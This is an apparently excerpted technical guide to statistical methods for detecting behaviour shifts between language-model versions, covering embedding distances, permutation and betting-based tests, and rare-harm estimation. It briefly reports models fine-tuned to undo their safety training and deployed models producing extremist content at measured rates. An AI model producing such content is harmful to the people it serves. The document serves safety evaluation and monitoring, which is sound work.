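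A classifier that estimates probabilities can also show which answers have become more common. If it gives refusals a 75% chance of coming from the new version, they are about three times as common there as in the baseline.

This approach can pick up any difference the classifier can learn, including trivial ones. If the new version ends every answer with a friendly sign-off, accuracy can reach 100% even if nothing else has changed. Reading the answers the classifier labels with the highest confidence will usually reveal this, and the evaluator can then delete the sign-offs and train again. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because a better classifier or more training data might reveal a difference.

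### Sliced Wasserstein distance

For single numbers, the Wasserstein distance only requires sorting and pairing. For embeddings there is no such order, and finding the cheapest way to match thousands of points is expensive. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects all the embeddings onto a line in a random direction ξ, which gives one number per text. It sorts the projected values a and b of the two sets, averages the squared gaps, and repeats this for many directions:

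SW² = average over ξ of (1/n) Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)²

Suppose the baseline's short answers are casual and its long ones formal, while the new version's short answers are formal and its long ones casual. With length and formality as coordinates, the baseline's answers are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the new version's are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both sets project to 0 and 1 on the length axis and on the formality axis. On the diagonal, however, the baseline's answers project to 0 and 1.41, while the new version's both project to 0.71, so the average squared gap is 0.5. Averaged over all directions, the squared gap is 0.18, so the distance is above zero and reflects the change.

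Most random directions capture little of a change that affects only one direction of the embedding. If the mean moves by a distance of 1 in a space of 1,280 dimensions, the average squared movement along a random line is 1/1,280. Multiplying the result by 1,280 restores the scale but magnifies the sampling error by the same factor.

### How SOL works

SOL, short for "sliced optimal transport for language", is the method that Kornhardt and colleagues proposed in October 2026. It keeps a hidden state for every token, so a text becomes a cloud of points instead of one point:

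1. **Read.** A fixed language model reads each text. With GPT-2 Large, a text of 300 tokens becomes 300 points in 1,280 dimensions.
2. **Project the points.** SOL projects every cloud onto a line in a random direction and sorts the values within each text.
3. **Even out the lengths.** It divides each sorted list into 64 equal parts and averages within them, so every text has 64 numbers.
4. **Project the texts.** It multiplies these numbers by the heights of a random smooth curve and averages the products, which leaves one number per text.
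5. **Compare.** It sorts the two sets of numbers, pairs them in order and averages the squared gaps.
6. **Repeat.** By default, it combines 1,024 directions with 1,024 curves. It averages the roughly one million results, multiplies by the number of dimensions and takes the square root.

Step 4 captures differences in how each text's points spread out. Suppose one text's projected values are 1, 2 and 3 and another's are 0, 2 and 4. Both average 2, but multiplying the values by weights of −1, 0 and 1 before averaging gives 0.67 for the first text and 1.33 for the second.

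Kornhardt and colleagues tested SOL against a simpler distance that averages each text's points first. They altered texts in ten ways and, for each distance, divided the score for the altered text by the score for unaltered text. This ratio was larger for SOL in nine of the ten cases. Shuffling selected words multiplied SOL's score by 15.8 and the simpler distance's by 10.7.

They also prove that the exact distance between two sets of texts is zero only if the sets are identical, provided the reading model never gives two different texts the same hidden state. The estimate from a limited number of directions and curves lacks this guarantee.

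### What SOL's tests found

**Mode collapse.** A model that keeps producing the same text has collapsed, although each copy may look fine. Kornhardt and colleagues took 3,000 web texts and replaced a growing share with copies of one of them. SOL rose sharply, but two standard measures did not reveal the problem. Token entropy, which measures the variety of tokens within each text, stayed at about 5.44. Generative perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the texts, fell from 14.1 to 8.9, which would normally count as an improvement.

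In another test, the reference was an equal mix of world news and sports. SOL rose steadily both when sports articles were removed and when business and science articles were added, with a perfect rank correlation to the size of the change.

**Edits at different positions.** The researchers shuffled a fifth of the tokens in either the first or the last 5% of each text, which affects 1% of all tokens. The table shows how far SOL's score rose above its value for unaltered texts:

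| Model that reads the texts | Rise after shuffling at the start | Rise after shuffling at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 112% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 135% | 5% |
| Dream 7B | 80% | 85% |

The top three models process text from left to right, so an early edit changes the hidden states of all later tokens, while an edit at the end changes only a few. With the default GPT-2 Large, SOL could therefore miss an update that only adds a closing disclaimer. MAUVE's standard embedding is instead less sensitive to early edits. Dream processes text in both directions and is about equally sensitive to early and late edits.

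**Sample size.** The theoretical upper bound on the sampling error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of texts, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many texts. Results were more encouraging in experiments with GPT-2 Large, where the score was stable with about 1,024 directions and curves. Up to about 5,000 texts, the choice of texts caused more variation than the random projections did, so collecting more texts helped more than adding projections.

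**Human rankings.** The researchers reused the human judgments of eight GPT-2 systems described earlier. The table shows worst-case rank correlations for texts of up to 256 tokens, the most that the judges saw:

| Judged quality | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | SOL, GPT-2 Large | MAUVE, Dream | SOL, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.976 |
| Interesting | 0.643 | 0.762 | 0.690 | 0.857 |
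| Sensible | 0.833 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.976 |

SOL does better in every row, but the evidence is weak. With eight systems, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.024, so the gap between 0.881 and 0.952 equals only three such swaps.

The scale of SOL scores also depends on the reading model. Two samples of real web text scored 0.20 against each other with GPT-2 Large and 2.07 with Dream, while texts from an ordinary language model scored 1.06 and 22.2 against real text. A score of 2 is therefore a poor match with GPT-2 Large but an almost perfect one with Dream. For comparison, an evaluator always needs to score two samples from the baseline against each other.

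Kornhardt and colleagues built SOL to compare generated text with a reference corpus, especially for diffusion models. They did not test it on two versions of an assistant. Their closest test varied the sampling temperature of GPT-2 Large, which scored 2.87 against real text at a temperature of 0.7, 1.01 at 1.0 and 1.43 at 1.3. SOL also pools all the texts without matching them by prompt, so differences between topics could hide a modest change in behaviour.

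### Precision and recall for generated text

A single distance cannot show whether generated texts differ from reference texts because they are poor or because they lack variety. Precision and recall measure these two problems separately. Both use a neighbourhood around each text, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside the neighbourhood of at least one reference text. Recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside the neighbourhood of at least one generated text.

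Suppose k = 1, the reference texts lie at 2, 4, 16 and 20 on a line, and the generated texts lie at 2, 3, 4 and 11. The generated texts at 2, 3 and 4 fall inside reference neighbourhoods and the one at 11 does not, so precision is 75%. Recall is also 75%, but this is too high. The generated text at 11 is 7 away from the nearest other generated text, so its neighbourhood stretches from 4 to 18 and includes the reference text at 16, which no generated text resembles.

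A third measure, coverage, avoids this problem. It is the share of reference texts whose own neighbourhood contains a generated text, and here it is 50%.

Kornhardt and colleagues used all three measures to compare two sampling methods for one diffusion language model, with k = 4. The more elaborate method raised precision from 77.5% to 80.0%, recall from 62.6% to 69.3% and coverage from 74.1% to 76.1%. It also needed about 47% more computation. The gain in coverage shrank to 0.25 points at k = 10, so evaluators should try several values of k.

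When the baseline version is the reference, low precision suggests that the version being tested gives new kinds of answer, which may be better or worse, and low recall suggests that it leaves out kinds of answer the baseline gave.

### Loss of variety within and between models

A simpler way to check for missing variety is to average the similarity between answers to the same prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They calculated the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

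Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 most similar answers to a request, these came from about eight models on average. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos for a social media page. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, used at a temperature of 2.0, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

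But answers to one prompt share a topic and often a format, so some similarity is unavoidable. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of the similarity they found.

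Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors about time in two dimensions and saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Among new answers collected from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer ideas also appeared. Among the answers that Jiang's team shared from 43 other models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% a weaver. Both sets of answers were therefore very concentrated, but around one idea instead of two.

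The original study had no human answers for comparison. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied some for 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three people and 23 open-weight models answering each prompt:

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

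The fair comparison is between different models and different people, because nobody asked one person the same question 50 times. The gap between those two groups is 0.093, and it held in every language except Basque. The larger gap of 0.200, between one model and different people, appeared with three embedding models and with a measure of shared four-character sequences. Cutting all texts to 500 characters hardly changed this larger gap. Together, the two 2026 studies are good evidence that models vary less than people do, though the difference is smaller than Jiang and colleagues' figures suggest.

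An evaluator can use average similarity to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. If it rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the new version has become more repetitive. If it falls, the evaluator should read the answers, because the smallest models Davey and colleagues tested seemed varied in some languages only because they produced gibberish. The system prompt must also stay fixed, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that a change of prompt reliably increased measured variety.

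Two versions can be equally repetitive and still behave differently, as when one always compares time to a river and the other always compares it to a thief. MMD captures this difference by measuring similarity between versions as well as within each one. With cosine similarity as the kernel, Davey and colleagues' averages give an MMD² of 0.857 + 0.857 − 2 × 0.750 = 0.214 for a typical pair of models.

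### What the embedding leaves out

Every distance in this section misses differences that its embedding or kernel doesn't capture. If two different answers have the same embedding, no calculation on the embeddings can separate them. A classifier can avoid this by taking the text itself as input, but it will still miss differences that its learned features don't capture.

Embeddings also differ in how sensitive they are to wording as opposed to meaning. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words in a set of texts, the squared SOL distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 Large. It rose by only 2–6% with three models trained to produce embeddings for search and similar tasks. Kornhardt and colleagues count this lower sensitivity as a fault because they want to detect any change in the text. Someone who cares whether the advice has changed, but not its phrasing, may prefer the less sensitive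 models.

The choice of embedding model can reverse a ranking. One diffusion model's output was closer to real text than an ordinary language model's when GPT-2 Large or OLMo computed the embeddings, but not when Dream did. Running the comparison with two unrelated embedding models is an easy precaution.

### Choosing a method

None of these experiments compared successive versions of an assistant, so the table is based mostly on how the methods work. The sample sizes are rough guides for detecting a broad shift.

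| Method | Answers per version | Meaning of the number | Wording or meaning | Cost after embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Thousands, unless the embeddings are short | No natural scale | Depends on the embedding | Very low |
| MMD | Hundreds | Depends on the kernel | Depends on the embedding and kernel | Moderate: compares all pairs |
| Energy distance | Hundreds | In the embedding's units of distance | Depends on the embedding | Moderate: compares all pairs |
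| Sliced Wasserstein | Hundreds to thousands | In the embedding's units of distance | Depends on the embedding | Low: sorts once per direction |
| SOL | About 5,000 | Comparable only with the same reading model | Sensitive to wording and word order | 1 second for 5,000 texts per set with GPT-2 Large, after 71 seconds of reading |
| Classifier | Hundreds to thousands | Easy to explain: share of correct guesses | Whatever separates the versions best | Training and testing a model |
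| Precision, recall and coverage | Thousands | Easy to explain: percentages | Depends on the embedding | Moderate: finds nearest neighbours |

For a single comparison, a classifier is a good place to start because its accuracy is easy to explain and its most confident guesses show the evaluator which answers to read. Energy distance is a useful second check because it needs no training or bandwidth tuning.

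## Deciding whether a difference is a real shift

Two samples of answers nearly always differ, even when both come from the same version. In the four-kinds example, the versions' true shares are 0.20 apart in total variation distance. But two samples of 20 answers each from the baseline would be about 0.19 apart on average, so chance could easily explain a distance of 0.20 between samples of that size. With 200 answers each, the average distance would be only about 0.06, and chance would be unlikely to produce a distance of 0.20.

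A two-sample test is a systematic way to compare two versions of a model. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions behave alike. The evaluator reports a shift when the p-value is below a level α, usually 5%. This limits the false-positive rate, which is how often the test detects a shift when there is none, to α. The test's power is how often it detects a real shift.

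### Comparing the baseline with itself

Before testing a new version, an evaluator should collect two sets of answers from the baseline and run the full comparison between them. Kübler and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Rerunning the same command flipped 1.3% of the items between right and wrong, and changing the engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped 2.4–2.8%. On one benchmark, accuracy moved by 0.53 points when only the hardware changed. Their tests did not classify any of these differences as a decline, but a team that reacted to every half-point movement could have mistaken the 0.53-point difference for a real change.

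*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, reported a change in Claude's results within five weeks. The researchers had run only one repeat per model, so they could not tell whether the change was real.

Apart from the model version, the two baseline samples should differ in the same ways as the samples in the real comparison, such as time of day and server. If the evaluator collects both baseline samples within ten minutes of each other but the new version's answers a week later, the check will understate ordinary variation.

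An evaluator who can easily run the baseline can compare it with itself many times. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) simulated 1,000 pairs of samples from a reference model and measured the distance within each pair. The p-value for another model is the share of these distances that are at least as large as that model's distance from the reference.

### How a permutation test works

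A permutation test needs no extra samples, because it reuses the answers that the evaluator already has:

1. Calculate the distance between the baseline's answers and the new version's.
2. Mix all the answers together and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the same distance between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (count + 1)/(shuffles + 1).

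If 4 of 999 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Both numbers include the actual grouping because, if the versions behave alike, each answer could equally well have come from either version, which makes the actual grouping as likely as any shuffled one.

Suppose the baseline's three toxicity scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the new version's are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 20 ways to split the six scores into two groups of three, and two of them give the largest difference in means: the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped. The p-value is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%, even though the scores do not overlap. With four scores from each version and still no overlap, the p-value would be 2 in 70, or 2.9%.

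The method works with any distance from the earlier sections. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare answers to an original prompt with answers to an altered one, and reports the observed distance as the effect size alongside the p-value. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a much cheaper measurement. It repeatedly requests a single token from two services and compares the average log probabilities they return.

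A codebook fitted to the mixed answers stays the same in every shuffle, because k-means never uses the version labels. A classifier is trained on those labels, so the evaluator has to retrain it after each shuffle or shuffle only answers left out of its training.

### Shuffling within prompts

When both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator should shuffle answers only within each prompt. If each version gives several answers per prompt, the evaluator pools that prompt's answers and randomly reassigns them to the two versions. If each version gives one answer, the evaluator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two. For a difference in means, a swap only reverses the sign of that prompt's difference.

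Shuffling across prompts would create groups with different mixes of easy and hard prompts and lose the precision gained by pairing. In the earlier Sonnet example with 1,000 prompts, it would double the difference needed for significance, from about 1.8 points to 3.7.

The distance must also compare responses prompt by prompt. In the earlier example of the painkiller and the home address, refusals rose on one prompt and fell equally on the other, so the pooled distance is zero and no shuffling can make it significant. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, therefore calculate an energy distance for each prompt and add them up. They then shuffle within prompts to get one p-value for the total.

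Gao and colleagues also compare answers only within the same prompt, using MMD with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed and watermarked versions of open models from 2023 and 2024. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

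### The four-kinds example as a chi-square test

For answers that fall into categories, the standard test is chi-square. Suppose that each version gives 200 independent answers, and that the samples happen to match the true shares exactly:

| | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Clarifying question | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline version | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| New version | 120 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
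| Expected from each if nothing changed | 110 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected = 1.8 + 20 + 0 + 10 = 31.8

The test has 3 degrees of freedom because three of the shares determine the fourth. If the versions behaved alike, the statistic would average about 3 and exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time. A value of 31.8 has a p-value of about 6 in ten million, so this is a clear shift.

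With 20 answers from each version and the same shares, the statistic is 3.2, about what two identical versions would produce, and the p-value is 0.36. Chi-square p-values are approximations that become unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule of thumb is that each should be at least 5. Here six of the eight expected counts are below 5, so an exact or permutation test is safer. A permutation test using every possible shuffle of the 40 answers gives a p-value of 0.40.

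This null result is only weak evidence that the versions are alike. With 20 answers from each version, the chi-square test would detect a shift of this size only about 29% of the time. Reaching 80% power would require about 70 answers from each.

A test on the mean finds no difference at either sample size, because both averages are exactly 0.725. The chi-square test ignores the order of the scores, so it can miss a small but consistent shift in one direction that a test on the mean could detect. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) draws the same distinction between a paired permutation test on means and a chi-square test.

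The test requires each version's 200 answers to be independent. Suppose instead that each version answered a different set of 20 prompts, ten times per prompt, and that answers clustered by prompt as strongly as the Sonnet agent's successes did. Each version's 200 answers would then carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. The corrected statistic would be about 4, which is not significant.

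### Testing many prompts or behaviours

An evaluator who tests 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.25% each here, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Gao and colleagues used it to audit commercial services with three sets of prompts, testing each set at a third of their overall 1% level.

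The correction applies when any one result is enough to flag a difference. Gao and colleagues accepted a service if it matched the reference model at either of two precisions, so they flagged it only when both tests found a difference. Requiring both results makes a false alarm less likely, so they needed no correction for that step.

The Bonferroni correction becomes strict with a thousand prompts, because each would need a p-value below 0.00005. If the aim is to find prompts worth reading, the evaluator can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5%/m. It then flags the prompt with that p-value and all those ranked before it. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60, the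 limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three prompts, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first.

Another approach is to combine the evidence into one answer. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this for several benchmarks:

- The pooled test treats all questions as one benchmark. It works best when a decline affects many tasks.
- The max-drop test asks whether the worst decline is larger than the worst one that chance would produce. It works best when only one task gets worse.
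- Fisher's method multiplies the p-values of the separate tasks and is a compromise between the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which allows a false-positive rate of up to 15%. This choice affected the result for one 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its pooled accuracy fell by 0.11 points with a p-value of 0.21, but the other two tests both gave p-values of about 0.013. Multiplying by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.04, which is still significant. However, this was one of six compressed versions of the same model, and the result would no longer be significant after also correcting for all six.

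Trying several distances, embeddings or codebook sizes and reporting the smallest p-value is another form of multiple testing. The evaluator should choose the main test before looking at the new version's answers.

### Checking again as answers arrive

Collecting answers in batches and stopping at the first p-value below 5% also raises the false-positive rate. For an ordinary test on an average, ten equally spaced checks raise it from 5% to about 19%. Richter and colleagues tried this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, comparing each of three models with itself and checking after every batch of 25 answers, up to 4,000. Two of the models each had false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%), and the third had none. With so few runs, this experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument.

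Testing by betting lets an evaluator check for a shift any number of times. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, under rules that make the game fair if the claim is true. The evaluator reports a shift when the stake has grown to 1/α, which is 20 for a significance level (α) of 5%.

In the earlier example of flipped test items, losses and gains are equally likely if accuracy has not changed, which makes the betting game simple. Suppose the evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets 30% of current wealth on a loss every time. Each loss then multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and each gain multiplies it by 0.7. After 80 losses and 40 gains, the wealth is 1.3⁸⁰ × 0.7⁴⁰, or about 830. After 60 of each, it is about 0.003.

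The threshold works because no betting strategy makes a profit on average in a fair game. If a gambler who started with 1 had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, they could stop there and would average more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. The chance is therefore at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop. This result is called Ville's inequality.

The size of the bet affects power. Betting 90% of the wealth on each flip would have left almost nothing after the same 80 losses and 40 gains. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) choose bets by averaging over the possible orders of the past data, because the actual order carries no information when observations are independent.

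### The behavioural shift audit

Richter and colleagues turned this idea into a test for whole distributions of behaviour scores. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scorer gives the answers scores b (baseline) and b′ (new version). A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The wealth W is then multiplied by a factor for each prompt:

W ← W × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/exp(ε)

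The tolerance ε is zero for now. If the two score distributions are the same, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the expected factor is 1 and the game is fair. If they differ, the network can learn to give higher values to scores more typical of the baseline, and the wealth tends to grow. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far. It must never bet on scores it has already trained on, because that would make the game unfair.

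This test can detect shifts that leave the average unchanged. In the four-kinds example, 45% of the baseline's answers score 0.5, compared with 25% of the new version's. Suppose that φ is 0.2 for a score of 0.5 and −0.2 for scores of 0 and 1. The factor is then 1.4 when only the baseline scores 0.5 (34% of prompts), 0.6 when only the new version does (14%), and 1 otherwise. The wealth would typically reach 20 after about 70 prompts, though a real audit would need more because the network first has to learn the values of φ.

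The tolerance lets the auditor ignore small shifts. The test measures distance as the largest gap between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce, which is at most the total variation distance between the two score distributions. If the distance is at most ε, the expected value of the numerator is at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε, dividing by it keeps the expected factor at or below 1.

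The test can still miss shifts larger than ε. Its power depends on whether the logarithm of the factor is positive on average, which is a stricter condition than an average factor above 1. In the four-kinds example, no choice of φ makes the logarithm of the numerator average more than about 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.1, the wealth would therefore tend to shrink, even though the distance can be close to 0.2. The proof that the test eventually detects a shift assumes that the network makes the wealth grow enough.

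#### The toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers to undo their safety training, and saved ten corrupted checkpoints of each. The models then continued a standard set of prompts, and Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of their continuations. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Detecting more distant checkpoints took fewer prompts.

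False positive rates stayed below 5% when each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds. When each of the ten corrupted Llama checkpoints was also compared with itself, nine gave no false alarms and one gave two in 24 runs (8%). At a true rate of 5%, chance would produce at least two alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time, so this result does not contradict the guarantee.

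In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or turning code into text. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five models in every run. The model that shifted most had been trained on code descriptions, stereotype detection and altered sentences, and it became more toxic than a version someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less.

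Average toxicity moved with both the Wasserstein distance and the network's distance across seven variants of Llama 3 8B (these five, the less restrictive model and the original with different sampling settings). These experiments therefore do not show a shift that was not visible in the average. The audit's demonstrated advantages are that it controls false alarms and can stop early. The mathematics implies that it can also detect a shift that leaves the mean unchanged, but this study did not test that on language models.

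#### The translation experiments

In the translation audit, Richter and colleagues compared two different models instead of corrupted checkpoints. They had Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, translate between English and either French or Spanish, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They set the tolerance at about 0.007, the distance between Llama 3 with plain prompts and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt. After 100 prompts, the test had found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs. This was an easy case, because the average BLEU score was 0.168 for Llama 3 and 0.297 for Aya.

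With larger models, the same rule gave a tolerance of about 0.060, because worked examples changed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 much more. Aya-23-35B's average BLEU score was 0.123, over 50% higher than the 0.079 for Llama 3 with plain prompts, but the test detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The choice of tolerance may well explain this result, although the smaller number of prompts also reduced the test's power.

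### Monitoring a service that keeps running

An auditor can also repeat a complete test at regular intervals. Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system sends 800 short requests to a service every few hours, compares the answers with a stored baseline and combines the p-values using methods related to betting. In trials, it flagged changes of model family, model version, engine and compression at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system raised one alarm per change, but Leshin and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate from long runs without changes. Comparing every check with the same baseline is also risky, because an unusual baseline will make all later samples look slightly different.

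For a monitor that never stops, a more natural guarantee is a minimum average time until a false alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, 2026) start a new bet of 1 with every observation and add up the wealth of all the bets. They keep adding bets because one started months ago might have lost most of its wealth by the time a change occurs. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α, and false alarms then come on average at least 1/α observations apart, provided the sample of earlier data is large enough. In their experiments, 30 texts were enough. With α = 0.001 and 100 observations a day, a team should expect a false alarm at most about once every ten days.

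They tested the method on clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted at a San Francisco hospital in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors with a fixed measure took longer to detect the change than monitors that learned what to measure as data arrived. The new drafts were more concise, and clinicians less often had to restructure them or remove unnecessary content.

### Large samples and small differences

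A significant result shows that a difference probably exists, but with enough data even a trivial difference is significant. If refusals rise from 5.0% to 5.2%, samples of 200,000 answers from each version give a p-value of about 0.004. In the four-kinds example, the chi-square statistic grew from 3.2 to 31.8 only because the samples were ten times larger, while the total variation distance stayed at 0.20. Evaluators should report the size of the difference and its margin of error alongside the p-value.

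Kübler and colleagues found a significant decline of 0.29 points when they stored part of Llama 3.3 70B's working memory at 8-bit precision. They note that a compressed model can still be useful if it loses some accuracy, because compression saves time or money. They also show that a flip rate is a poor substitute for a test. Two 8-bit settings of Llama 3.1 8B had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second significantly reduced accuracy.

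A non-significant result does not show that a difference is small either, as the test with 20 answers demonstrated. To show that a difference is small, an evaluator has to set a tolerance and test whether the difference lies within it. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use betting to decide whether accuracy has improved by more than the tolerance, worsened by more than the tolerance, or changed negligibly. A judge model helps choose which answers people should label, and items on which both versions give the same final answer need no label. In their experiments, their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives.

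Such a verdict covers only accuracy. In the earlier example with 60 gains and 60 losses, the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is ±1.8 points, so an evaluator with a tolerance of 2 points could call the change negligible even though 120 answers switched between right and wrong.

Tolerances can also hide the gradual drift described earlier. Ten updates that each lower the score by 0.9 points would all pass a tolerance of 1 point, but together they would lower it by 9 points. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) offers "no-regression" verdicts that remain valid over a sequence of updates, but these verdicts apply to losses that depend only on the model's prediction and don't cover a judge's ratings.

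The tolerance should be based on the consequences of a change. If a support service answers a million questions a month and its staff can handle 2,000 additional refused customers, its tolerance for refusals is 0.2 percentage points. With a 5% refusal rate and independent samples, the team would need about 150,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming that a new version with the same refusal rate stays within this limit. A team that cannot collect that many should say that it cannot rule out a harmful increase, rather than widen the tolerance until the version passes.

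Familiar differences are easier to measure, but they justify a tolerance less well. Gao and colleagues found that one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Richter and colleagues took their tolerances from changes in sampling settings and prompts. Such comparisons show that users may already encounter variation of that size, but not that it is harmless.

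A tolerance on an overall distance also does not restrict which answers may change. In the four-kinds example, a limit of 0.05 on the total variation distance would allow refusals to double from 5% to 10%, as long as no other kind of answer became more common. If refusals matter most, they need a separate limit.

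## Looking for rare behaviour

Rare but harmful behaviour also needs its own limit, because an overall distance can hide it as easily as an average can. Suppose harmful answers go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A service that gives a million answers a day would then produce 1,000 harmful ones instead of 100. But the total variation distance between the versions grows by only 0.0009, and so does the average of a score that gives harmful answers 1 and all others 0. Sampling error can easily hide a change of that size. In the four-kinds example, two samples of 10,000 answers from the same baseline would be about 0.009 apart on average, ten times the change caused by the extra harmful answers.

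### How many answers it takes

If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the probability that n independent answers include no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate when none of the n answers is harmful. An evaluator who finds no harmful answers among 300 can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1%, which is a hundred times the baseline's rate in this example.

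| Aim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 answer at least once | 30,000 |
| Measuring a 1-in-10,000 rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value | 250,000 |
| 75% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 from each version |
| 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 from each version |

These figures assume a perfect scorer. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. In 30,000 answers from each version, it would flag about 33 from the baseline (3 harmful and 30 harmless) and 60 from the new version (30 harmful and 30 harmless), so a tenfold rise in harmful answers would look like less than a doubling. There are few enough flagged answers for people to read them all.

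Large developers can collect samples of this size. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They then compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The actual rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Neither version gave an extremist answer to OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which were drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The simulation correctly forecast a rise, but a much smaller one, from 0.7 to 1.3. The size of the real rise is uncertain, because a rate of one in a million is based on very few cases.

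For GPT-5.4, the researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. For the chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds to stay below 5%, each kind had to occur about once in 35,000 replies, or an average of 20 times in the whole sample. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

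### High quantiles and the worst share of answers

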